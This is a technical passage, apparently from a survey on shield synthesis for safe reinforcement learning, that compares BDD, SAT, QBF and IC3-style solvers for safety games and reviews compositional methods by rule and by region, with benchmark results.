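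| | 2014 (569 problems) | 2018 (234 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple BDD Solver | 542 | 165 |
| Realizer | 539 | did not enter |
| SafetySynth | did not enter | 160 |
| AbsSynthe | 536 | 157 |
| Basil | 520 | did not enter |
| Solved by no tool | 13 | 24 |

The drop from 95% to 71% for the leading tool does not mean that the solvers got worse, because the organisers used every available benchmark in 2014 but a selection in 2018, and they cut the time limit from 5,000 to 3,600 seconds. There is also little sign of rapid progress. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) reports that 20 of 234 problems could not be solved by any tool, and *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) reports 22 of 234.

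Running solvers on four cores helped somewhat in 2018. AbsSynthe solved 176 problems by running several algorithms in parallel, and TermiteSAT, which combines a BDD solver with a SAT-based one, solved 179.

The 2018 figures remain the natural reference point. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) cover the 2018 to 2021 editions in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*. They write that the safety track received no new or updated tools after 2018, and they give no new counts for it. The website of SYNT, the workshop that hosts the competition, still lists safety circuits as one of the two problem classes for 2026.

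In the 2014 benchmark most like a shielding problem, a robot on a square grid must avoid a moving obstacle that covers 2 × 2 cells. The obstacle may normally move only every second step, but it can break this rule a limited number of times. At least two tools solved the game on a 96 × 96 grid with 43 violations allowed, where the positions and the violation counter alone have about 3.7 billion combinations. No tool solved the 128 × 128 grid with 59 violations allowed, which has about 16 billion.

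In these successes, the tools only decided whether the controller can win. When they also had to produce a controller as a circuit, none succeeded even on a 24 × 24 grid with 7 violations, which has only 2.4 million combinations. A pre-shield can avoid this bottleneck because it needs the relation of allowed actions, not a circuit that picks one. For a grid this small, a table of the winning region would also work. It would take up only about 600 kB, even with an extra bit for whether the obstacle has just moved.

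### Early shield tools

The prototype by Bloem and colleagues applied BDDs to shields for hardware. In their traffic light example, a highway crosses a farm road, and the shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both lights must be red before green switches from one road to the other. Besides the error state, the automaton for these rules has three states: green on the highway, green on the farm road, and red on both.

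If the controller shows green to both roads while the farm road has priority, the shield can leave the farm road green or turn both lights red. It then continues from both resulting automaton states until later outputs rule one out, which is how the 2^|R| sets of automaton states arise.

A symbolic solver can give each automaton state its own bit, so that |R| bits describe any of these sets without the solver having to list them all. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues report that the synthesis tool sdf, a successor of SDF by Ayrat Khalimov, avoids this kind of explicit construction in the same way. The diagrams over those bits may still become too large.

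Bloem and colleagues also let the shield deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after an error. If a second error occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its corrections. The synthesis procedure turns these requirements into a set of safety games.

*DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) takes a more general approach. The user writes hard requirements, which must always hold, and soft requirements in order of priority. The tool translates them into an automaton and solves the resulting safety game to get the most permissive controller, which contains the same information as a pre-shield's relation of allowed actions.

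For each state and input, DCSynth then picks the allowed output that best satisfies the soft requirements, in order of priority. A soft requirement to keep the original controller's output turns the result into a post-shield. The choice is greedy, so the smallest correction at one step may lead to more corrections later.

DCSynth stores the automaton's transitions in diagrams whose leaves are successor states instead of 0 and 1. These diagrams compress the many combinations of inputs and outputs, but the tool still lists the automaton's states individually. This approach suits rules that involve many signals but depend only on a short history. Similar diagrams with numbers at the leaves can store probabilities.

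Measurements by Wakankar and colleagues show how quickly computing time and memory use grow when a controller must remember more past cycles. In one benchmark, an arbiter shares a bus among n clients and must serve any client that has been waiting for n cycles. Computing the controller took 0.014 seconds and 3.3 MB of memory for four clients, 0.33 seconds and 22.4 MB for five, and 14.8 seconds and 334.5 MB for six. Adding the sixth client multiplied the time by about 45 and the memory by about 15. These are ordinary controllers, but the tool computes shields by the same steps.

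### When explicit solving is faster

A bit vector needs one bit per potential state, whereas a BDD node takes at least 16 bytes, or 128 bits, in a typical library. The diagram therefore saves memory only if it has fewer than one node per 128 potential states. For a single car, the bit vector takes 4 bytes and the eight nodes take 128 bytes. Explicit solvers also do simple work on each state, while a symbolic solver spends time looking up nodes, combining them and searching for better variable orders.

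An explicit solver has the greatest advantage when few of the potential states are reachable and it explores only those. Strix, an explicit-state tool by Philipp Meyer, Salomon Sickert and Michael Luttenberger, starts to solve the game before it has finished building it and skips parts that turn out to be irrelevant. In the 2018 competition's track for rules in temporal logic, Strix solved 267 of 286 problems, while the BDD-based sdf-hoa solved 242. Jacobs and colleagues note that sdf-hoa did best on one family of benchmarks, a buffer between senders and receivers. The competition compared whole tools, including their translation of the rules into automata, at which Strix is particularly strong, so the results cannot show how much of its lead comes from explicit solving.

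A test within a single tool, Tom van Dijk's Knor, had the opposite outcome. Knor solves parity games, which generalize safety games, and can represent them explicitly or with BDDs. On the 122 problems of the 2020 competition, the solving time was 12.71 seconds for its explicit version, 1.57 seconds for its BDD version and 6.84 seconds for Strix. But these games were small, and the participants observed that most of the effort went into reading the input and building the game. On 217 harder problems the following year, the BDD version of Knor solved 216 and Strix solved 150.

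The size estimate from the previous section helps in choosing between an explicit solver and a BDD solver. A set of 10^9 potential states fits into 125 MB as a bit vector, so an explicit solver is a reasonable first try for a game without probabilities if each state has few moves. At 10^12 states, the bit vector needs 125 GB and each pass over the game takes hours, even at 100 million transitions per second. A BDD solver may finish such a game in seconds if the game's variables are only loosely linked, but otherwise it may run out of memory before the first pass.

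## Solving the game with SAT, QBF and IC3-style solvers

When diagrams grow too large for memory, a solver can store sets of states as lists of clauses instead. A clause is a group of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". A state belongs to the set if it satisfies every clause. Given such a list, a SAT solver either finds values for the variables that satisfy all the clauses or proves that none exist.

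SAT solvers have largely replaced BDDs in model checking, which verifies finished designs, as Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016) point out in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*. BDDs still dominate in synthesis. Demiurge, a tool from Graz and Linz, was the only entry in the 2014 and 2015 synthesis competitions that did not rely on them. A game alternates between "there is a move" and "for every move". BDD libraries can eliminate both quantifiers, while a SAT solver handles only the first.

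### When clauses are shorter than diagrams

Each clause rules out a block of states. In the car game, (¬v₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₁) rules out all states with v₁ = 1 and d₂ = d₁ = 0, meaning those with speed 2 or 3 and a gap of 0 or 1. The order of the bits does not affect the number of clauses. Three clauses describe one car's winning region, so ten independent cars need 30, whereas the diagram had 80 nodes under a good order and 236,192 under a bad one. For the five linked pairs, the clauses (x ∨ ¬y) and (¬x ∨ y) make one bit of a car equal to the same bit of its partner. The links take 50 clauses and the gaps take 15, whereas the diagram had more than 8 million nodes under the car-by-car order.

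A better variable order would also have made that diagram smaller, but no order keeps the diagram for multiplication small. Clauses can describe a multiplier compactly if every gate in its circuit gets its own variable. The clauses (¬g ∨ x), (¬g ∨ y) and (g ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) encode an AND gate g with inputs x and y, so a 16-bit multiplier with 2,450 gates becomes about 7,000 clauses.

Collision rules are more compact as decision diagrams than as clauses. On a 128 × 128 grid, a position takes 14 bits. Without extra variables, the rule that a robot and an obstacle must never share a cell needs 16,384 clauses, one for each cell, because any clause that rules out two collisions also rules out some harmless state. A decision diagram that alternates the bits of the two positions needs only 42 nodes. The learning algorithms below produce clauses over the state bits alone, so they need all 16,384 clauses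 to express this rule.

### Learning the winning region clause by clause

Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl (2013), in *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, start with a clause list F for the safe states and add clauses until F describes the winning region. In each round, they use a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which handles both quantifiers, to check

∃s ∃e ∀a: F(s) ∧ ¬F(δ(s, a, e)).

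The formula is true if F contains a state s in which the environment has a move e that forces the play out of F, whatever the agent does. Such a state is losing for the agent and must be removed from F. The formula assumes that the environment moves first. If the agent moves first, the quantifiers become ∃s ∀a ∃e.

Removing lost states one at a time would take far too long, so the algorithm generalizes each one. It writes the state as a conjunction C of literals, one for each bit, and tries to drop them in turn. A literal can go if, for the shortened C, the formula

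∃s ∀e ∃a: C(s) ∧ F(s) ∧ F(δ(s, a, e))

is false, which means that the agent cannot be sure of staying in F from any of the states C now covers. Each dropped literal doubles the size of the block. The negation of the remaining conjunction is a clause, which the algorithm adds to F before it searches for the next lost state.

In the car game, F starts as the single clause (d₂ ∨ d₁ ∨ d₀), which requires a gap of at least 1. Suppose the solver first finds the state (d=1, v=2), where e = 0 causes a crash even if the car brakes. This state is the conjunction v₁ ∧ ¬v₀ ∧ ¬d₂ ∧ ¬d₁ ∧ d₀. The solver can drop ¬v₀ because (d=1, v=3) is also lost. It can then drop d₀ because this adds only states with a gap of 0, which are already outside F. Dropping any other literal would include a state in which the agent can stay in F. Negating the remaining conjunction gives the new clause (¬v₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₁).

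In the second round, the solver might find (d=2, v=3), which generalizes to v₁ ∧ v₀ ∧ ¬d₂. This cube also covers (d=3, v=3), from which braking can lead to (d=1, v=2), a state no longer in F. The new clause is (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₀ ∨ d₂). In the third round, the solver finds no lost state, and the three clauses describe exactly the 24 winning states.

The algorithm computes the winning region exactly. It removes a state only if the environment can force the play out of a set that still contains the whole winning region, so it never removes a winning state. When it stops, the agent can stay in F forever from every state left in F, so none of these states is losing.

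The order in which the solver finds states affects the intermediate clauses. If it had started with (d=2, v=3), the first clause would have been the weaker (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₀ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₀), because the solver would not yet have ruled out (d=3, v=3). The algorithm deletes such a clause once it learns a shorter one that implies it.

An earlier QBF method by Stefan Staber and Roderick Bloem followed the passes of the BDD algorithm directly. Its formula for pass n contained n copies of the transition relation and 2n quantifier alternations, so each pass was harder than the last. The learning algorithm needs many more solver calls, but each formula contains only one copy of the transition relation.

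### Replacing the QBF solver with two SAT solvers

The same paper describes a variant with two SAT solvers. The first looks for a state in F from which some environment move and action lead out of F. The second looks for an action that stays in F for the same state and environment move. If there is none, the state is losing, so the algorithm generalizes it and adds a clause. If there is one, the move does not help the environment in that state, so the algorithm excludes the pair from the first solver's search.

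Both steps use unsatisfiable cores. When a SAT solver proves that a set of literals contradicts a formula, it can also report a subset that already contradicts it, and the algorithm drops the other literals.

Suppose the first solver proposes (d=2, v=1) with e = 0, where accelerating causes a crash. The second solver finds that braking avoids it. The core is the single literal ¬v₁, because braking from speed 0 or 1 leaves the car stationary, so the gap cannot shrink. It therefore excludes every state with speed 0 or 1, which is half of all states. The next candidate must have speed 2 or 3. If it is (d=1, v=2), the algorithm learns the same clause as before.

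The method is slow when answers do not generalize to other inputs. In one benchmark, the controller has to output the sum of two numbers, so nearly every input needs its own answer. With 8-bit numbers, Bloem, Egly and colleagues counted about 65,000 rejected candidates, close to the 65,536 possible inputs, and the run took 90 seconds. With 10-bit numbers, the run reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

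They solved this by writing out the quantifier over actions. In the car game, a single SAT query can require that both braking and accelerating lead out of F, so every state the solver finds is lost. The formula needs a copy for each action, so it stays small for an agent with five actions but not for hardware with many output bits. For a buffer with 23 output bits, a plain expansion of the transition relation would have taken 56 GB. After simplification, the entire run needed 680 MB.

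A second improvement uses reachability. The algorithm may remove a winning state if no run from the initial state can reach it without leaving F. This shortens the clauses, but the shield is then suitable only for runs from that initial state, as with any removal of unreachable states.

### IC3-style solvers and game trees

IC3 is a model-checking algorithm by Aaron Bradley that keeps a separate set of clauses for each number of steps. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider adapted it to games in 2013, and Chiang and Jiang later developed a similar synthesis method. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl summarize the 2013 method.

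For each k, the solver keeps a set L_k that contains at least all states from which the environment can force a violation within k steps. L₀ is exactly the set of unsafe states, while the later sets start out too large and shrink. To check whether the initial state is lost within k steps, the solver looks for an environment move after which every action leads into L_(k−1). If there is none, the state is safe for k steps, and the solver removes it from L_k together with similar states. If there is one, it may still not force a violation, because L_(k−1) may be too large. The solver must then first determine whether the successors are lost within k−1 steps. These postponed checks are called proof obligations.

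Suppose the car starts at (d=4, v=3), k is 2 and L₁ still contains (d=2, v=2). With e = 0, braking leads to that state, so the solver checks whether it is lost within one step. Braking again leaves a gap of at least 1, so the state is not lost. The solver removes it and similar states from L₁ and finds that the initial state is safe for two steps.

The search ends when the obligations lead to unsafe states against every possible action, which means the initial state is lost, or when two consecutive sets become equal. If the sets become equal, the environment cannot force the play into that set from outside, so the system can stay safe forever from any state outside it. These states include the initial state but may not include the whole winning region, so a shield built from them may be stricter than necessary, as with abstraction.

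*Solving Games without Controllable Predecessor* (Narodytska et al., 2014) solves games without using sets of states. Its method considers a limited number of rounds and builds a tree containing only some of a player's moves. A SAT solver searches for replies that defeat this partial strategy, and whenever it finds them, the method adds moves to the tree. For a car at (d=3, v=3), a single branch in which the environment plays e = 0 twice is enough to show that the environment wins, because every combination of braking and accelerating ends in a crash. The method determines the winner from one starting state without computing a winning region, but a shield needs the answer for every state the agent may enter.

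### Which problems favour which solver

Bloem, Egly and colleagues compared the methods on 350 problems from 16 benchmark families, with limits of 10,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved, including those correctly found to have no controller. The plain BDD solver is a student project with automatic reordering, and the IC3-style solver is the researchers' own version of Morgenstern and colleagues' method. The SAT column includes the expanded quantifiers and the reachability option.

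| Family | Problems | Plain BDD | AbsSynthe | QBF learning | SAT learning | IC3-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | 16 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Factory assembly | 15 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Buffer | 48 | 48 | 48 | 7 | 37 | 7 |
| Bus arbiter | 27 | 21 | 27 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Hard-drive controller | 16 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Barrel shifter | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 16 families | 350 | 281 | 311 | 193 | 279 | 209 |

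Plain BDDs and SAT learning have almost equal totals, but they solve different problems. SAT learning solves only 3 of the 16 problems in the grid robot family, the most relevant one for shielding, even though these games have just 19 to 41 state bits. The hard-drive controllers have 55 to 326, yet the IC3-style solver finishes each of them in a fraction of a second. The number of state bits is therefore a poor guide to which solver to use. The difficulty of stating collisions in clauses is a likely reason for the poor results on the grid, though the researchers do not give one.

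In the 2013 experiments, SAT learning was much faster than the BDD solver on a barrel shifter, which moves the bits of a word by a variable number of places. The BDD solver took 2 seconds for 16 bits but could not solve the 32-bit version within 10,000 seconds, because it could not build the transition relation. SAT learning took 0.1 seconds for up to 128 bits. On a buffer for 16 senders, however, the BDD solver took 5.5 seconds and SAT learning took 4,600.

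BDD running times can also be erratic. For one version of the bus arbiter, the running time fell from 9,300 seconds with nine connected devices to 271 seconds with ten, probably because the solver happened to find a better variable order.

The formulation of a problem can matter more than the choice of solver. Morgenstern and colleagues reported times under 10 seconds for the largest arbiter and buffer problems, on which the reimplementation of their method did badly. When Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl translated the original versions of these two problems, most of their own solvers also finished in about a second. The arbiter and buffer files in the table came from a BDD-based tool and had been tuned for it by their developers, so they may favor BDDs.

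Demiurge contains all the learning methods and can run several in parallel. With three threads, it solved 307 of the 350 problems, four fewer than AbsSynthe. Jacobs and colleagues report that the version entered in the 2018 competition was unchanged from previous years. SAT solvers have improved since then, and Demiurge calls them as separate components, so a new comparison could give a different result.

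### From clauses to a shield

Part of Demiurge's success comes from a template method. It fixes a template with N clauses and has a solver choose the literals so that the resulting set contains the initial state, contains only safe states and never forces the agent to leave. This set doesn't have to be the largest winning region. If there is no solution, the method doubles N. It works especially well on counters, where it solved every problem in less than 8 seconds, while step-by-step learning may need half a billion rounds for 30 bits.

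However, it can produce a very restrictive shield. If the car starts at rest with a gap of 7, no single clause works, but the pair (¬v₁) and (d₂ ∨ d₁ ∨ d₀) does. These clauses describe 14 of the 24 winning states, and a shield built from them never lets the car exceed speed 1. The parallel version of Demiurge combines this method with clause learning and can also return a set that is too small, so the fact that it solved 307 problems does not mean it found a minimally restrictive shield for each.

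Once the clauses for the full winning region are known, a pre-shield needs no further solving. At runtime, it feeds each action into the model's next-state circuit and checks whether the result satisfies the clauses. If the agent moves first, the shield repeats this check for every environment move. In the car game, it checks three clauses for each of two successors per action. If there are many environment moves, eliminating e in advance may be better, but the resulting formula could be much larger.

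A shorter clause list makes the check faster. Demiurge can test each literal and clause with a SAT solver and delete it if doing so leaves the set unchanged. For the smallest buffer problem, this reduced the list from 124 clauses with 995 literals to 111 clauses with 849 literals.

For a post-shield, Demiurge can build a circuit that chooses the replacement action. Like the BDD tools, it handles the action bits one at a time, but for each bit it learns a list of clauses that separates the situations where the bit must be 1 from those where it must be 0.

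Bloem, Egly and colleagues tested this step on 267 problems, again with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The best single SAT method produced circuits for 250 of them, the parallel version for 263 and AbsSynthe for 261. The methods differed much more in circuit size. The 233 smallest circuits from the SAT method had at most 2,383 gates, while those from the plain BDD solver had up to half a million. For one hard-drive controller, the SAT method's circuit had 66 gates and the BDD solver's had 3.7 million.

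These results agree with those of the competition. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* reports that none of Demiurge's three methods performs as well as BDDs on its own. But together they solved more problems than any other tool in the 2015 track that required a finished circuit.

### Shields for hidden states and numbers

The experiments above concern controllers, mostly for hardware. Work on shielding has used SAT solvers mainly for more specialized problems, such as partial observability, where the agent cannot see the full state and has to track the set of states it might be in. A model with n states has up to 2^n − 1 such sets. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2021) used a SAT solver to compute winning regions over these sets, which can then be used to restrict a learning agent.

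*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) covers rules about numbers, written in LTL modulo theories. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules with operators such as "always" and "next", and the extension allows these rules to include numerical comparisons. In the paper's example, the environment chooses an integer x and the shielded system chooses an integer y at each step. If x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1, and if x ≥ 2, the current y must be less than x.

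Each variable has infinitely many values, but the rule depends only on whether x < 2, y > 1 and y < x are true. Boolean abstraction replaces these comparisons with Boolean variables and adds a formula specifying which combinations are possible. An ordinary Boolean solver can then handle the game. If x = 2, for example, y > 1 and y < x cannot both be true, because there is no integer between 1 and 2. No shield exists for integers, but if the variables were real numbers, y = 1.5 would always satisfy the rule.

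The method covers only a fragment of the logic in which synthesis is decidable. Rodríguez and colleagues leave for future work rules that carry richer numerical data from one step to the next. Engineers would therefore probably have to use a finite number of bits to encode dynamics such as the car's, where the new gap depends on the old one.

### Explaining why no shield exists

If no shield exists, an engineer needs to know which part of the rule or model to change. The environment's full winning strategy may be too large to read, so Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short list of moves that breaks the rule whatever the system does. They make k copies of the rule, one for each step, and check

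∃x₁ … x_k ∀y₁ … y_k: the rule fails within k steps.

In the integer example, k = 1 has no solution. For k = 2, the solver returns x = 1 followed by x = 2, which requires the second y to lie strictly between 1 and 2.

Such a fixed list does not always exist, because the environment may have to react to what the system does. The quantifiers then alternate, as in ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂. If k is large enough and the solver can decide the alternating formula, this method finds a violation for every safety rule that has no shield. The two kinds of explanation can point to different faults. In a drone example, a fixed list of gusts shows that the modelled wind is too strong for any controller, while a reactive explanation shows that the model unrealistically lets the wind change direction at every step.

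Rodríguez and colleagues tested two methods on 16 specifications. One applies Boolean abstraction and then a QBF solver, and the other uses an SMT solver, which handles the numbers directly. For fixed lists of up to 100 steps, QBF solving took 8 to 14 seconds and SMT solving took 11 to 19. They conclude that QBF soon overtakes SMT, but the QBF times exclude the abstraction, which took another 3 to 7 seconds. With that included, QBF was faster on only 9 of the 16 specifications.

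Reactive explanations took far longer to compute. With a limit of 10 steps, the QBF approach finished all 16 specifications in 341 to 5,343 seconds each, and the SMT approach finished 11. With 20 steps, the QBF approach finished 8 and the SMT approach 3. Real specifications may need longer searches. For example, if one requirement has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another has a deadline of 20 seconds, the model needs 100 steps.

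## Splitting one game by property or by region

The solvers described so far each take one game containing every rule and variable. An engineer can often split the problem first, either by giving each safety rule its own game or by dividing the state space into regions.

### One game per rule

Suppose the learning agent on the 10 × 10 grid must not collide with any of the three other agents, which gives three rules, one per agent. For each rule, the engineer lists the variables it depends on, using the same procedure as for leaving variables out of a model. If the other agents don't react to one another, each rule depends only on the positions of the learning agent and one other agent. Three games with 10^4 states each then replace one game with 10^8 states. If all agents move at once and have up to five moves each, the total number of transitions falls from at most 6.25 × 10^10 to at most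 750,000.

Each game has its own pre-shield, and the combined shield allows an action only if all three pre-shields do. An action that loses one of the small games also loses the joint game, so the combined shield blocks only actions that lose the joint game. However, it may not block all of them.

Suppose the learning agent moves first in each round, and each pursuer then stays put or steps to a neighbouring cell. A single pursuer can never catch the agent. If the pursuer is on a neighbouring cell, the agent steps to another cell next to its own, which the pursuer cannot reach in one move. Otherwise the agent stays put. All 9,900 positions without a collision are therefore winning for the agent in each small game.

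Suppose the agent is in the top left corner, with the first pursuer on the cell to its right and the second on the cell below. The first game allows only the step down, because the first pursuer could enter the corner if the agent stayed. The second game allows only the step to the right. The agent can win each game separately, but no action is allowed in both.

In this example the joint game is lost from every position, because two pursuers can always catch an evader on a rectangular grid, a known result about the pursuit game "cops and robbers". The three small games together still accept about 97 million joint positions, none of which is winning in the joint game. Checking PAC-MAN's ghosts one at a time, as Jansen and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

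Shields that agree on an action in the current state can still reach a later state where they agree on none, so checking only the current state isn't enough. *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (Filiot, Jin and Raskin, 2010) gives an example in which two games both allow the actions o₁ and o₂ at the start. After o₁, one of the environment's replies leads to a state where the games have no action in common. A correct shield must therefore allow only o₂ at the start.

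### Solving the joint game from a smaller start

Filiot and colleagues call the complete list of safe moves in each position the master plan, which is the same thing as a pre-shield. If Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the master plans of games G₁ and G₂, they prove that

MP(G₁ ⊗ G₂) = MP(G₁[Λ₁] ⊗ G₂[Λ₂]),

where MP stands for the master plan, ⊗ joins two games and G₁[Λ₁] is the first game without the moves that Λ₁ rules out. The solver can therefore discard every locally losing move before it builds the joint game, and the result is still exact. In terms of sets, it starts the usual passes from the intersection of the local winning regions instead of from all safe states.

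How much this saves depends on how much each small game rules out. On the grid, the starting set does not shrink, because every position without a collision is winning in each small game. A BDD solver can still benefit by using the intersection to simplify the next-state functions before the first joint pass, as Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016) do in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*.

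The solver can also send information back to the small games. In the backward algorithm of Filiot and colleagues, one joint pass finds moves that lead to a state without a common action. The algorithm removes a move from a small game once no joint state allows it, then solves the small games again. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

### When the small games are enough

The rules need not be solved jointly if they depend on separate parts of the action. If one rule concerns only a robot's arm and another only its wheels, any safe arm movement can accompany any safe wheel movement. The rules may also share variables that the robot cannot influence.

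The joint game is also unnecessary if one fallback action satisfies every rule. In the car game, braking is always allowed, so with ten vehicles ahead, ten 32-state games give the same shield as the joint game, which has 4.3 billion states. A state is winning in the joint game if its speed, paired with each gap, is winning in the small game for that gap. About 626 million states meet this condition.

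Both cases satisfy the more general condition that, in every state that is winning in all the small games, the shields all allow at least one common action. If the agent always takes such an action, the play stays inside every local winning region forever. For an agent with few actions, a single SAT query can search for a state that violates the condition. If there is none, the combined shield is exact.

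A similar test exists for rules that require something to keep happening. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) describes winning behaviour with lists of moves that the agent must never take, must keep taking or may take only finitely often. To combine two rules, the method merges their lists. If the lists don't conflict, an agent that follows the merged lists wins from any state in the intersection of the two rules' winning regions. If they do conflict, for example because one list forbids a move that the other requires, the method adjusts the rules and solves again within the intersection. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) extends the approach to games with chance.

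*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) reports that conflicts became more likely as the number of rules grew in four benchmark games with 26 to 55 states. Those experiments used rules about recurring events, so their conflict rates may not apply to safety rules.

### Results from reactive synthesis

Filiot and colleagues tested their method in a tool called Acacia, using benchmarks that included a scheduler with a growing number of clients. For two clients, splitting made little difference, taking 0.81 seconds compared with 0.94 for the best undivided method. For seven clients, it reduced the time from 28.8 seconds to 4.0. Most of this gain came before any game was solved, because building the automata took 3.0 seconds instead of 26.5.

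The larger benchmark is a buffer that passes data from two senders to several receivers. The undivided method could not even build the automaton for this specification. The table gives the combined size of the small automata and the time taken to solve the games for each way the tool joined them.

| Receivers | Automaton states | All at once (s) | In a binary tree (s) | In an order chosen by the user (s) |
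|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 265 | 36.9 | 125.6 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 1,116 | 889 | 1,164 | 335 |
| 7 | 2,399 | 2,311 | Timeout | 1,651 |

The automata are small, but the game tracks sets of their states, so it can be much larger. Even after the split, each additional receiver multiplied the best time by about three to eight. These times are also for finding only one winning strategy. Acacia's final step skips parts of the game that this strategy doesn't need, and Filiot and colleagues note that this shortcut cannot produce the full master plan. Computing a minimally restrictive shield could therefore take longer.

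The researchers saved further time by dropping assumptions about the environment that shared no variables with the rule. On one benchmark this cut the total from 10.3 seconds to 1.6. Dropping assumptions never makes a result unsafe, because the agent then has to cope with a less restricted environment. But it can make a solvable problem unsolvable, as happened in one of their examples.

Brenguier and colleagues added splitting to the BDD solver AbsSynthe. Their program examines the circuit that raises the error signal and breaks it into separate error conditions. It split 351 of 674 benchmarks, into an average of 29 games each. In 75 of theblenchmark problems, the controller multiplies two Boolean matrices, so each cell of the result depends on one row and one column. The ordinary algorithm solved 36 of these problems, and the compositional one solved all of them.

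Splitting did not always help. For 46 buffer problems, it raised the number solved from 6 to as many as 15. For 108 versions of the AMBA bus arbiter, the ordinary algorithm solved 106, while the three compositional algorithms solved 84, 76 and 93. Across all 674 benchmarks, the ordinary algorithm solved 572 problems, and splitting solved another 20. Brenguier and colleagues recommend running the algorithms in parallel.

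In *Compositional Safety LTL Synthesis*, Bansal, De Giacomo and colleagues present Gelato, a tool that solves the game for each rule, deletes the losing states and merges equivalent ones. It then combines the two smallest automata, solves and shrinks the result, and repeats this until one automaton is left. Gelato can stop as soon as it finds that an intermediate game is lost. When the automata become too large, it switches to BDDs and no longer merges states.

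With limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB, Gelato solved 2,325 of 2,500 problems, compared with 1,771 for Strix and 1,753 for SSyft, a tool for the same class of rules. Nearly all of its lead over SSyft came from one of the two benchmark families. In the other, where each rule uses variables chosen at random from a pool of 20, Gelato solved only three more problems. No problem had more than about five rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about specifications with dozens. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) applies the same idea to rules about finite runs.

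### One shield per region

A rule that depends on every variable cannot be split in this way, but the engineer can still divide the state space into regions. This is difficult at the borders, because a state there may be safe only if the agent can stay safe in the next region.

The car game can be divided into a near region, with gaps of 0 to 3, and a far region, with gaps of 4 to 7. Suppose the solver handles the far region first and treats every near state as safe unless it is a crash. The far region's shield then allows accelerating at (d=4, v=2), which can lead to (d=1, v=3). That state is not a crash, but neither action can prevent one from there, so the near region's shield blocks both and leaves the agent with no allowed action.

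Treating all border states as unsafe would avoid this, but the agent could then never take an action that might lead out of its region. A better solution is to exchange results between regions. The near region has four lost states besides the crashes, and the solver marks them as unsafe when it solves the far region again. The two shields together then match the original one exactly. In general, the solver has to repeat the exchange until it finds no new lost states in any region.

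In an ordinary game, splitting by region reduces the memory needed at any one time and lets several processors share the work, but it does not reduce the total number of states. The benefit is much greater under partial observability, where the solver works with sets of possible states. Splitting a 64-state model into four separate regions of 16 states cuts the maximum number of these sets from 1.8 × 10^19 to about 262,000 in total.

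### Shields for partially observable models

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) use this kind of split in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. Each part contains a region's own states and all the states the agent can reach from them in one step. Those outside the region are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there whatever it does. Unsafe states stay unsafe in every part that includes them. The researchers compute a shield for each part with the SAT-based method of Junges, Jansen and Seshia.

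At runtime, all parts receive the same history of observations and actions. Each part uses this history to track which of its own states are possible, and together these sets contain every state the agent might be in. If the agent might be in either the top left or the top right quadrant, it may take only actions that the shields for both quadrants allow.

Some rules also require the agent to reach a target. If the target lies in another region, the shield uses border states that lead towards it as local targets. Each region's part of the game must account for every state in which the agent might arrive from a neighbouring region.

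Carr and colleagues prove that if the parts cover the whole model and include all its initial states, no sequence of allowed actions reaches an unsafe state. Their theorem does not guarantee that an allowed action always exists. They describe the absorbing border states as conservative, but in the car game this construction produces the dead end at (d=1, v=3). Uncertainty about the current state can also leave no allowed action, because the only safe action in one possible state may be unsafe in another.

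They tested the method in four grid environments:

- In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze with fixed traps. It doesn't know where it starts, sometimes moves two cells instead of one, and can tell only whether it is on a trap or at the exit.
- In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery sensors must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- In Evade, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. It sees only nearby cells unless it gives up a move to scan the whole grid.
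- In Intercept, the agent tries to catch a robot before it leaves the grid, and sees only its own surroundings and a central corridor.

The researchers divided Obstacle and Refuel into four quadrants each. Evade and Intercept each have 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the robot's. Both methods ran on a computer with 32 GB of memory, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

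| Environment, grid width | States, undivided | Time (s) | States per part | Total time for all parts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | Timeout | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Timeout | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade, 16 | Timeout | Timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 |
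| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 |

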